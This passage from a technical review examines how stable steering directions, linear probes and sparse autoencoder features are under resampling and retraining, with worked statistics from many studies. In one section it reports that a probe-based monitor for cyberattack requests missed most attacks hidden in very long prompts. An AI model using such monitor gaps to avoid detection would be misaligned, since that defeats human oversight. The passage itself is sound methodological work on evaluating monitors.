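Comparing directions computed from two separate halves of the data avoids the overlap. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of $c$, the direction from all the data should have a cosine of about $\sqrt{2c/(1+c)}$ with the true direction. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports split-half cosines of at least 0.91 for most of its directions, which implies a cosine of about 0.98 or higher with the true direction. The exceptions were the image directions for emotions and spatial relations in two of the models. Their split-half cosines were between 0.45 and 0.84, and the lowest implies a cosine of about 0.79 with the true direction.

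A split-half test has to keep examples that share a source, such as a speaker, in the same half. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) examines emotion directions in a speech model, built from recordings of ten speakers. The researchers put five speakers in each half, so that no voice appeared in both. The anger directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.65 with each other, far above chance, but anger also had a cosine of 0.60 with surprise. For happiness, the cosine was 0.60 between halves and 0.59 with surprise. Sadness was much more distinct. Its cosine between halves was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the nearest other emotion. The size of this gap separated the emotions that steering could produce from those it could not.

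Roughly a third of the apparent similarity between different emotions came from using the same speakers for both. A random split of the recordings would not have revealed this, because every voice would have been in both halves. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) similarly warns that high bootstrap stability does not rule out a confound in directions read from trained classifiers.

### Moving the wrong way

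Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested seven types of training prompt on the same 36 datasets. They built each direction from 250 pairs and applied it to 500 other questions. For each question, they measured how much higher the model scored the answer that shows the behaviour than the other answer, with and without steering.

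All seven prompt types raised this gap on average, but the intended answer became less likely for 29% to 43% of the test questions, depending on the prompt type. In individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. A drop in likelihood does not always change the answer the model gives.

Sampling error in the direction is unlikely to explain much of this. Even with $s = 31$, a direction estimated from 250 pairs has a cosine of 0.94 with the true one. The more basic problem is that steering applies the same shift to every input, although different inputs may need different shifts.

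Suppose that, along some axis, the activation for the intended answer lies one unit to the right of the activation for the other answer on 70% of questions and one unit to the left on 30%. The average difference is 0.4 units to the right. With 500 pairs, its standard error is about 0.04, so the average will point right in practically every resample. Right is still the wrong direction for 30% of the questions, and collecting more pairs will only make the estimate of the same average more precise.

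Im and Li's formula shows how much of the average squared distance between paired activations a single steering vector can remove. Without steering, this distance is $V + \lVert\mu\rVert^2$. The best vector removes only $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ of it, a fraction $1/(1+s)$, or about 3% when $s = 31$. Removing 3% can still be enough to change an answer, because much of the remaining distance may reflect the content of each question and have no effect on the behaviour. But Im and Li note that the best vector on average is not necessarily the best for each example.

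The average effect can also look convincing even when steering worsens the results on many inputs. If effects follow a normal distribution and 43% of them are negative, the average effect is about 0.18 standard deviations above zero. With 500 test questions, that average is about four standard errors above zero, which most researchers would report as a clear success.

Increasing the steering strength helps only to a limited extent. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts barely responded at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 moved almost all of them, but often made the text incoherent or took it off topic. For prompts that move the wrong way rather than barely responding, steering somewhat harder will probably make matters worse.

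### Which behaviours steer well

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how well steering will work for a behaviour. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering direction. In the earlier example, 70% of the cosines are 1 and 30% are −1, so the agreement is 0.4. Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions on which steering moved the model the wrong way.

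A dataset with high agreement has to converge quickly. If the differences have similar lengths, a single difference has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{1+s}$ with the true direction, which is 0.18 for $s = 31$ and 0.5 for $s = 3$. Braun found faster convergence on the more steerable datasets, but this largely repeats the result for agreement.

The second predictor is how well the two kinds of activation separate along the steering direction. Braun and colleagues measure this with the discriminability index:

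$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

Here $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average positions of the two groups along the direction, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1, $d'$ is 4 when both standard deviations are 0.5, and 1 when both are 2. The groups barely overlapped on the most steerable datasets and overlapped heavily on the least steerable ones. Braun calculated $d'$ from training activations, which somewhat inflates it because the direction comes from the averages of those same activations.

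Both measures are useful because they need no steering experiments, but the evidence for them comes from one model and multiple-choice questions. They rank whole datasets, so they can't predict which inputs steering will fail on.

Stability no longer predicts steering success when the prompt type changes. Some of Braun's prompts included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour and a question with no answer attached. On most datasets, the direction computed from ten such pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the 500-pair reference, which implies an $s$ of about 1. These directions steered no better than the others. One likely reason is that every pair in a dataset used the same two opposing instructions. Any difference in their wording affects every pair similarly, so it makes the average more stable even if it is unrelated to the behaviour.

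Whether resampling is redundant also depends on $s$. Braun and colleagues remark that it is redundant with 200 to 500 pairs because the cosines exceed 0.99. Two separate sets of 200 pairs would have a cosine of 0.995 if $s = 1$, but only 0.87 if $s = 31$.

### Different directions with similar effects

The directions from the seven prompt types had similar average effects, although their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. They also tended to succeed on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types. But on individual questions, Braun found much weaker correlations, some of them negative. Two directions can therefore have similar average effects while working on different questions.

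In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied whether steering makes models more open about what influenced their answers. They added a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Steering worked reliably only in Gemma-3 12B, the largest of their three models. It raised the share of responses that mentioned the professor cue by 26 percentage points on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), 10 on BBH (reasoning puzzles) and 6 on GPQA (graduate-level science).

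These effects depended far more on the dataset the researchers applied a direction to than on the dataset it came from. Across datasets and models, a transferred direction's effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the target dataset's own direction, and at 0.22 with the transferred direction's effect on its original dataset. The 0.97 is too high because the researchers measured both effects on the same test questions. When they used separate halves of the questions, the correlation fell to 0.75, a drop Nguyen and colleagues attribute to noise in the smaller samples.

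The BBH direction also worked on MMLU, despite a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the MMLU direction. But the BBH direction came from layer 3 and the MMLU direction from layer 10. The layers in between transform the activations, so adding the BBH direction at layer 3 could produce a change close to the MMLU direction by layer 10. Measuring the resulting change in activations at layer 10 would show whether it does.

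A comparison within a single layer avoids that problem. On GPQA, directions optimized to produce particular sentences were almost perpendicular to the mean-difference directions, with cosines of at most 0.04 in absolute value. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour does not require a shared direction. But the mean difference had an effect of only 6 points in this setting, with a 90% margin of error of 9 points, so the methods may look similar because none of them had much effect. All four construction methods had clear effects on MMLU, of 24 to 28 points, so the cosines between those directions would be better evidence.

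Some small net effects also came from larger changes that offset each other. On GPQA with the professor cue, 22% of responses began to mention the cue under steering and 16% stopped. With a cue about hacking the grader, both figures were 15%, so the average change was near zero even though 30% of responses had changed. On MMLU, 29% began and only 3% stopped. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how many of these changes would occur under any disturbance of that size.

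Conversely, different components can give nearly the same direction. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds steering directions by averaging over the SAE features in a circuit. When the researchers drew the contrasting examples twice, the circuits for sycophancy had an edge overlap of only 0.58, but the directions had a cosine of 0.97 and the average effect was $0.073 \pm 0.003$. For toxicity, the edge overlap was 0.77 and the cosine was 0.90. Averaging over many features makes the choice of any one edge less important. However, two draws are too few to estimate the spread well, and a stable average effect doesn't show how many inputs moved the wrong way.

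### Comparing whole subspaces

Steering some behaviours may require several directions. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) developed Neural FOXP2, a method for making Llama 3 8B answer in Hindi or Spanish by default. They give the model the same content in English and in the target language and record the differences between its feature activations. A singular value decomposition then finds the $r$ directions that capture most of those differences. These directions span a subspace, such as a plane when $r = 2$.

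Comparing the directions one by one can make a stable subspace look unstable. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span the same plane as (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), but every cosine between the two sets is 0.71 in absolute value. Principal angles avoid this problem. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on. Saha and colleagues resample the matched sentences, recompute the subspace and average the squared cosines of these angles:

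$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(P_b P_{b'})}{r} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\cos^2\theta_i$$

Here $P_b$ and $P_{b'}$ are the projection matrices onto the subspaces from two resamples. The two sets of vectors above score 1. A floor and a wall that meet along one line have principal angles of 0 and 90 degrees, so they score 0.5.

These scores are not comparable with ordinary cosines. With a single direction, the score is the cosine squared, so a cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.81. Opposite directions score 1, although one would steer towards Hindi and the other away from it. Two random subspaces of $r$ directions each, in a space with $D$ dimensions, have an expected score of $r/D$, which is 0.005 for five directions in 1,000 dimensions and 0.25 for five in 20. Saha and colleagues first restrict the space to a small set of language features, which raises this baseline. Since bootstrap resamples also share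 examples, even subspaces fitted to noise would score above the baseline.

They report a bootstrap stability of 0.91 for the full method and 0.18 for prompting the model to answer in the target language. Prompting involves no steering subspace, so it is unclear whether these figures measure the subspace overlap defined above.

### Which quantity to resample

To test a claim about representation, for example that a model represents altruism along a particular direction, the researcher should resample the direction itself. The two halves of the data should then differ in speakers, templates or instructions, and the researcher should compare how closely the directions from the two halves match each other with how closely they match related directions.

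A claim that steering increases a behaviour overall depends mainly on the average effect, and a stable direction is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. If the claim is about the method, each resample should redraw the training pairs, rebuild the direction and test it on newly drawn held-out inputs. If the claim is about one finished vector that a developer plans to use, the vector should stay fixed and only the test inputs should vary.

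Anyone who relies on steering to control a model's individual responses needs to know how often it moves the output in the intended direction, and by how much. The frequency is easy to estimate. If steering moves the output the wrong way on 30% of 500 independent test inputs, the standard error of that percentage is about two percentage points.

Resampling can also show whether more training data would help with the inputs that steering fails on. The researcher builds, say, 50 directions from resampled pairs and counts how many move each test input the right way. If 48 of the 50 move an input the wrong way, that input needs a different intervention, because a more precise estimate of the same average will fail on it too. If about 25 move it the right way, the effect on that input is small compared with the noise in the direction, and more pairs may settle which way it moves.

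## How stable are probes, and what does a stable probe show?

Researchers mostly judge probes by their accuracy, but resampling can test three different parts of a probe result:

- the accuracy, or error rate, on new examples
- the direction, meaning the vector of weights that the probe applies to the activations
- the selection, since researchers usually train probes at many layers or from many random seeds and report the best one.

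A probe's weights, its AUROC, and the choice of layer or seed can each be stable while the others are not, so each needs its own procedure. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes two bootstraps for a classifier that detects malicious instructions hidden in a text. To measure the uncertainty of the weights, the researchers redraw the training examples 200 times and refit the classifier each time. To measure the uncertainty of its AUROC, they keep the fitted classifier and redraw only the test examples. Testing whether the choice of layer or seed is stable also requires repeating that choice within each resample.

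### Accurate probes that disagree

When activations have more dimensions than there are training examples, infinitely many weight vectors give identical scores on the training set. If the training activations are (1, 0) for "yes" and (−1, 0) for "no", the weights (1, 0) and (1, 1) score both examples identically, although their cosine similarity is only 0.71. If new activations vary little along the second coordinate, both probes will also be accurate on them.

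Sampling noise has a similar effect. Suppose the average activations for "yes" and "no" lie 8 units apart in 2,048 dimensions, and individual activations scatter around them with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. A researcher averages 32 examples of each class and uses the difference between the averages as a probe. Small errors in each of the 2,048 coordinates add up, so the probe's direction has a cosine of 0.58 with the true one. It still classifies about 99% of new examples correctly, because the classes are so far apart. A second probe built the same way from 64 new examples would also reach about 99%, but the cosine between the two probes' directions would be about 0.33.

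### Six moral concepts

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured this problem in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers and 2,048-dimensional activations. The probes covered six concepts from a theory in moral psychology: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each probe learned from 32 training pairs to distinguish sentences about one concept from matched neutral sentences. Reblitz-Richardson resampled the pairs 200 times, retrained the probe each time and compared its direction with that of the original probe. A probe counted as stable if the cosine similarity averaged above 0.8.

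| Layers | Average cosine | Directions above 0.8 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.740–0.796 | 0 of 18 | 88–100% |
| 3–5 | 0.767–0.830 | 11 of 18 | 94–100% |
| 6–15 | 0.792–0.852 | 59 of 60 | 94–100% |

The early directions are less stable, but accuracy barely shows this. Accuracy is also imprecise here because each test set had only 16 sentences, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%.

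Directions were no more stable in a larger model, OLMo-2 7B, where 110 of 192 passed the threshold. For probes of moral dilemmas, which had only 16 training pairs each, Reblitz-Richardson lowered the threshold to 0.7, and 239 of 240 passed. Having less data is a reason to expect less reliable directions, but it doesn't justify using them to support the same claim.

### How high is a cosine of 0.8?

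The cosine similarity expected by chance between two unrelated directions in $d$ dimensions is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.022 for 2,048 dimensions. This is the right baseline for probes trained on separate data. *Fresh in memory* (2025) makes this comparison with probes that identify which stage of fine-tuning introduced a name to a model. Probes from separate fine-tuning runs had clearly similar directions. When the researchers trained one run's probes on random labels, the cosines fell to about zero.

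As with steering directions, bootstrap resamples have a far higher chance level, which is 0.71 for a difference of averages. A probe that fits every training example perfectly and gives repeats no extra weight would score about 0.80, because a resample of 32 pairs contains about 64% of the distinct pairs and $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.80$. Reblitz-Richardson's probes don't match either case exactly, but noise alone may produce scores close to the bar of 0.8. Repeating the 200 refits with shuffled labels would give the actual baseline. The high test accuracy shows that the directions contain real signal, but it doesn't show how precise they are.

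For directions that are averages, an average cosine of $c$ between the resamples and the original implies a cosine between two separate datasets of about

$$2 - \frac{1}{c^2}$$

A typical value from the later layers, 0.82, becomes 0.51. This conversion is only a rough guide for trained probes, but it affects the paper's main conclusion. Reblitz-Richardson found an average cosine of about 0.26 between the directions for different moral concepts and concluded that the model represents them as distinct but related. If two noisy estimates of the same concept's direction have a cosine of only 0.51, noise must also be lowering the measured similarity between different concepts. Correcting for this gives a similarity of about 0.26/0.51, or 0.5.

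The conclusion still holds, since a cosine of 0.5 still means distinct but related. Noise is also unlikely to have created the relationship, because six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, had an average cosine of only 0.013 when measured with the same procedure and number of pairs. The evidence is much weaker on exactly how separate the moral concepts are.

The probes' random starting weights affected these cosines too. When Reblitz-Richardson tracked the average cosine through the model's early training without fixing the probes' seed, it jumped between about 0.28 and 0.38. Fixing the seed removed the jumps, but a smooth curve from one seed doesn't show how much the result depends on that seed.

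### Three fitting rules, three directions

Some disagreement between probes would remain even with unlimited data. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's, such as when one asks for JSON and the other for plain text. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of the prompt to predict which instruction the model would follow. They fitted the probes in three ways:

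- The difference of means is $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations for the two outcomes.
- The covariance-adjusted rule is $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, where $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary together within each outcome. It gives less weight to directions with a lot of noise.
- Logistic regression searches for the weights that best predict the outcome, with a penalty on large weights.

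Their best balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on the two outcomes, were 0.81, 0.97 and 0.92, each at a different layer. The table shows the similarity between the directions, averaged over layers.

| Pair of fitting rules | Average absolute cosine |
|---|---|
| Difference of means and covariance-adjusted | 0.022 |
| Difference of means and logistic regression | 0.069 |
| Covariance-adjusted and logistic regression | 0.296 |

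The chance level in this model's 4,096 dimensions is 0.016, so the difference of means and the covariance-adjusted direction are only slightly more similar than two random vectors.

Suppose, for example, that one coordinate of the activation is $s + e$, where $s$ is 1 or −1 depending on the outcome and $e$ is noise with a standard deviation of 1. Another coordinate contains only $0.1e$. The average activations differ only in the first coordinate, so the difference of means points along (1, 0) and classifies 84% of examples correctly. Subtracting ten times the second coordinate from the first removes the noise, so the weights (1, −10) classify every example correctly. The cosine between the two directions is only 0.10, and more data would not bring them closer, because the difference of means describes how the activations change with the outcome, while the other weights describe how best to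 predict the outcome from the activations.

With unlimited data and no penalty, logistic regression converges to the covariance-adjusted direction if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. A strong penalty pulls it towards the difference of means instead. Noise may also have contributed to the low cosines in Llama, because each logistic regression was fitted to slightly fewer examples than there were dimensions. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation on 5,000 examples, which left 4,000 for each fit.

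A baseline classifier given only which instructions were in conflict, how they were worded and which side gave each one reached an accuracy of 0.80. The difference-of-means probe, at 0.81, therefore shows little about the model's internals, whereas 0.97 is a substantial improvement over the baseline. High accuracy also did not identify the best direction for steering. In a test on four of the conflicts, the covariance-adjusted direction separated the outcomes best but raised compliance with the developer only from 13% to 16%. The average of four logistic-regression directions, one for each conflict, raised it to 53%.

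*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the stability of probe weights and the difference of means, using 150 logistic probes from two models. Researchers trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time. Across probes, the median cosine between the two least similar weight vectors was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other, compared with 0.99 for the difference of means. Any two of these training sets share three quarters of their examples, so even weight vectors that reflected only noise would have a cosine of about 0.75. The weights are therefore much less certain than 0.82 suggests, while the difference of means is stable.

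### Agreement between scores

Two probes with different weights may still give similar scores to real activations. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) measures this with a covariance-weighted cosine:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1^\top \Sigma w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top \Sigma w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^\top \Sigma w_2}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the activations, so the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores. In the noise-cancelling example, the ordinary cosine is 0.10 but the correlation is 0.71.

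The researchers took a version of a detector of AI-generated images that combines eight directions and refitted it five times. The combined direction scored 0.963 on this measure, while the eight individual directions averaged 0.289. The detector's output is therefore repeatable, but an interpretation of any one of its eight directions would probably not hold after a refit.

### Picking the best of 100 seeds

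Many of the Gemini probes for detecting cyberattack requests are small neural networks with no single direction to compare, so Kramár and colleagues measured the uncertainty of the probes' performance. For each type of probe, they trained 100 copies from different random seeds, kept the copy with the lowest loss on validation data, and reported its test loss. The test loss is a weighted average of error rates that gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts.

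The ordinary bootstrap works badly for a choice like this. If we draw 100 seeds with replacement, the best one appears in 63% of the resamples and wins every time it appears. The second best wins another 23%, and the third best 9%. The interval would rest almost entirely on the test losses of three seeds. Kramár and colleagues used a smoothed bootstrap instead:

1. Record the validation loss and test loss of each seed as a point, leaving out failed training runs.
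2. Spread each point into a small cloud of probability. Together, these clouds estimate the distribution that the seeds came from.
3. Draw a new set of artificial seeds from this distribution.
4. Pick the one with the lowest validation loss and record its test loss.
5. Repeat the last two steps 20,000 times and report the middle 95% of the recorded losses.

Kramár and colleagues set the width of the clouds with Scott's rule, a standard formula. For 100 seeds, this adds noise with a standard deviation of about 46% of the spread between seeds. That is a lot of smoothing, and a different rule could noticeably change the intervals.

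An interval from this procedure shows how much the test loss would vary if someone trained another 100 probes and picked the best. It doesn't cover a change in the training data or the test prompts. The same chart includes an interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Kramár and colleagues tested as a classifier by running it once without randomness. That interval covers only the sampling error of the test set.

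Choosing the seed on validation data reduced the test loss by only 0.008 on average compared with the median seed, and for one type of probe it slightly increased the loss. The type of probe mattered far more. The median seed's test loss ranged from 0.064 for a simple linear probe to 0.025 for the best design.

### Redrawing whole families of scenarios

The choice of layer can be unstable when the validation data contain few independent examples. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) studied models that can call external tools, for example to filter job candidates. They trained a probe at every layer to predict, before the model answered, whether it would propose a harmful tool call, then selected the layer with the highest balanced accuracy on 2,560 responses.

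These responses came from only 16 scenarios in 11 families of related requests, translated into five languages and sampled many times. To calculate confidence intervals, Bonás and colleagues resampled whole families with replacement 10,000 times, keeping each family's translations and repeated responses together. Resampling single responses would have made the intervals much too narrow, as it would with prompts from shared templates.

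For Qwen3.5-9B, the probe at the selected layer had a balanced accuracy of 97%, but only two of the 2,560 responses were harmful, and both came from the same family. The probe detected both; if it had missed one, its balanced accuracy would have fallen to roughly 72%. The family was absent from 3,491 of the 10,000 resamples, so balanced accuracy was undefined in those. In the rest, accuracy on harmful responses depended on the same two responses, so even a narrow interval would be weak evidence of how the probe would do on new harmful requests.

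Bonás and colleagues also warn that their intervals describe each layer separately and don't adjust for their having picked the best one. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) give a similar warning in *Encoded but Not Decoded* about taking the highest accuracy over many layers when probing for sentence structure.

Nested cross-validation avoids this bias. The researcher sets aside part of the data, chooses the layer using only the rest, scores the chosen probe on the part set aside, and repeats this with different parts. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this method on its factual-correctness probes and estimated the bias at no more than 0.026 AUROC in the two models it reports. This supports the paper's accuracy figures, but to claim that one particular layer is special, the researcher should also redraw the families many times, repeat the choice each time and report how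 often each layer is chosen. If several layers are chosen about equally often, the choice between them is mostly noise.

### Monitoring and claims about representation

A probe used as a monitor needs stable error rates on the data it will be used on, even if its direction changes with every retraining. Refitting the probe on its original data is a weak test of whether those error rates will hold. In the Gemini study, the simple linear probe varied very little between seeds, with a test loss of 0.064 for the median seed and 0.061 for the best. Yet the version Kramár and colleagues selected, which was trained only on short prompts, missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, compared with 14% of attacks in short ones.

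Cho and colleagues found a similar failure when they changed the dataset. Probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, had AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, another dataset of correct and incorrect answers. An AUROC below 0.5 means that a probe ranked incorrect answers above correct ones more often than not. Probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the information was present but the TruthfulQA probes used the wrong direction. For Qwen2-7B, training on several datasets raised the average AUROC on datasets not used in training from 0.66 to 0.91.

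A monitor also needs a threshold that works on new kinds of text. When Reblitz-Richardson applied the moral probes to short stories about dilemmas, the probes still ranked the moral text above its neutral counterpart in more than 95% of pairs. But the scores had shifted, so with the original thresholds the authority and loyalty probes classified the texts little better than chance. AUROC would not show this failure, because it depends only on the ranking.

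A claim about how a model represents something needs a stable direction, and the method used to fit it has to match the claim. A difference of means suits a claim about how activations change when a property is present, while probe weights suit a claim about how another component could read that property. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that these two directions can be almost perpendicular for the same feature, although they must align closely if both vectors have lengths near 1.

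*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the risk of relying on only one of them. It reports average cosines below 0.06 between the weights of probes for six properties and interprets this as evidence that the model represents the properties independently. But a single shared axis explained 68% to 97% of the variance in the differences of means. Low cosines between weights could reflect independent representations, probes that cancel a shared signal, or noise. Comparing probes from separate halves of the data, as with the emotion directions in the speech model, would help rule out noise.

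## Do the same sparse autoencoder features reappear after retraining?

Retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a new dictionary whose features may differ from the original's, because training starts from random weights and can end in many solutions with similar reconstruction errors. Researchers therefore have to match features between the two dictionaries before they can tell which ones recur. Retrained probes are easier to compare because each is trained to detect the same property.

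### Matching features between dictionaries

Researchers usually count two features as the same if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 45 degrees. That is a demanding standard in a space with many dimensions. In a dictionary of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest one to a given direction would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.14.

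The simplest way to match features is to find the nearest neighbour in dictionary B of each feature in dictionary A. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs the features one to one to maximize total similarity. The two methods can give different matches, as in this example with two features in each dictionary.

| Cosine similarity | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

B1 is the nearest neighbour of both A1 and A2, so the simple method finds a match for both. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because those similarities add up to 1.4 and the other pairing totals 1.2. A1's similarity to B2 is below 0.7, so A1 counts as unmatched. The choice of method hardly matters in real dictionaries. When Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues tried both for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the two sets of matched features had a Jaccard index of 0.978.

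The paper that prompted concern about retraining, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), used a stricter matching rule. It required a match between both the encoder vectors, which compute a feature's coefficient, and the decoder vectors, which are the feature directions. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. In Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the share was 30%. The share fell when the dictionary was larger or more features could be active at once, and rose with longer training.

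Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest feature in the second SAE was almost unrelated to it.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each of the others, only about 1% would be missing from all eight ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$). Some features must therefore be much more likely to reappear than others, and an average overlap doesn't show this.

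### A reappearance probability for each feature

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on GPT-2's layer 7 activations. These were TopK SAEs with $k = 64$, which keep the 64 largest coefficients for each activation and set the rest to zero. For each feature in one SAE, they calculated the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contained a match. This fraction estimates the probability that the feature will reappear in a new training run.

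The average was about 0.75. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, 10% in at most 5%, and the rest, more than a third, fell in between. These shares varied a lot between models. The share of features that almost never reappeared ranged from 0.5% in one layer of Gemma-2 2B to 47% in a large dictionary for Pythia-160M.

This is stability selection with random seeds in place of half-samples. SAE training is the base procedure, the reappearance probability is the selection frequency, and 0.95 is the threshold. But the bounds on false selections don't apply here, because they require a fixed list of candidates, whereas an SAE feature can be any of infinitely many directions. They also cover randomness from sampling the data rather than from changing the seed.

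All 96 SAEs saw the same activations in the same order, so a probability of 0.95 applies only to new starting weights, not to new text. Varying the data as well is harder. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, rejected the bootstrap because redrawing millions or billions of activations takes too much memory and storage. Training each SAE on a different stream of text would avoid the storage problem and test the seed and the data together.

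### How many retrainings a claim needs

If the seeds are independent, the number of reruns that contain a given feature follows a binomial distribution. A feature with reappearance probability $p$ turns up in all of $n$ reruns with probability $p^n$. The 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

$$p_{\min}^{\,n} = 0.05, \qquad p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Reruns containing the feature | 95% lower bound on $p$ |
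|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 0.22 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.34 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.55 |
| 8 of 8 | 0.69 |
| 19 of 20 | 0.78 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 of 59 | 0.95 |
| 95 of 95 | 0.97 |

A feature that reappears in all five reruns could therefore still be missing from almost half of all training runs. It would have to reappear in 59 out of 59 reruns to support a claim that it reappears at least 95% of the time, and each rerun takes more compute as the model gets larger. Showing that a feature rarely reappears is just as hard. A feature that Paulo and Belrose found in only one of their nine SAEs could still have a reappearance probability of up to 0.31.

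These bounds hold for one feature chosen before the reruns. Someone who searches a whole dictionary for features that reappear in every rerun will also find some that did so by chance. A feature with $p = 0.5$ has a 1 in 32 chance of reappearing in all five reruns, so about 31 out of 1,000 such features would pass.

On the other hand, the bound ignores what is known about features in general. If the GPT-2 features between the two extremes have reappearance rates spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.95, then about 90% of the features that pass five out of five belong to the group that reappears in at least 95% of runs. This reasoning is only safe for an SAE whose features have a similar distribution, and the range from 0.5% to 47% shows how much the distribution can change.

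Claims about a whole dictionary need far fewer retrainings. Three or four SAEs give a fair estimate of the average reappearance probability, because each comparison covers thousands of features.

### What the unstable features contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues set the coefficients of randomly chosen features to zero and measured the effect on explained variance, which is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. They also measured GPT-2's error in predicting the next token when it continued from the SAE's reconstruction. Unstable features, which almost never recur, are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features, which almost always recur, so the researchers set four unstable features to zero for every stable one. Removing the unstable features barely changed either measure, while removing a quarter as many stable features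 did much more damage.

The automatic descriptions of the two groups also differ. Among features with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appears in the descriptions of 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable feature responds to words that start with "Div", and a typical stable one responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 could tell the groups apart with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

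But both damage measures are averages over all tokens, so a feature that fires on one token in 10,000 could be decisive there and hardly affect the average. Paulo and Belrose found that the features missing from every other SAE tended to fire least often, so the masking test is weakest for those features.

### One subspace, several dictionaries

A feature may be unstable because each SAE covers the same part of the activation space with different directions. Suppose the activations for some concept fill a plane. One SAE covers it with features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can produce any point in the plane by adding positive amounts of two features. But each feature is 60 degrees from the nearest feature in the other SAE, a cosine of 0.5, so every feature counts as unmatched.

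*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an SAE can represent a concept that forms a continuous curve or surface. A small group of features can span the space that contains the shape, as in the example, or many features can each cover a small region of the shape.

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for a shared subspace among the unstable features of GPT-2. They first calculated the effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions over which a set of directions spreads. It was about 500 of the 768 dimensions for unstable features and 620 for equally large sets of stable ones. They then found that the main directions of one SAE's unstable features captured nearly as much of the variance of another SAE's unstable features as the second SAE's own main directions did.

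As with steering subspaces, chance agreement rises with the number of directions, from 13% for 100 of 768 dimensions to 65% for 500. Agreement on the first hundred or so directions is therefore much better evidence than agreement on the full 500. In a separate test that supports the same conclusion, a classifier trained to recognize unstable features from their directions in one SAE worked almost equally well on another.

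Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared subspace could cause such instability by building artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features for the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25.

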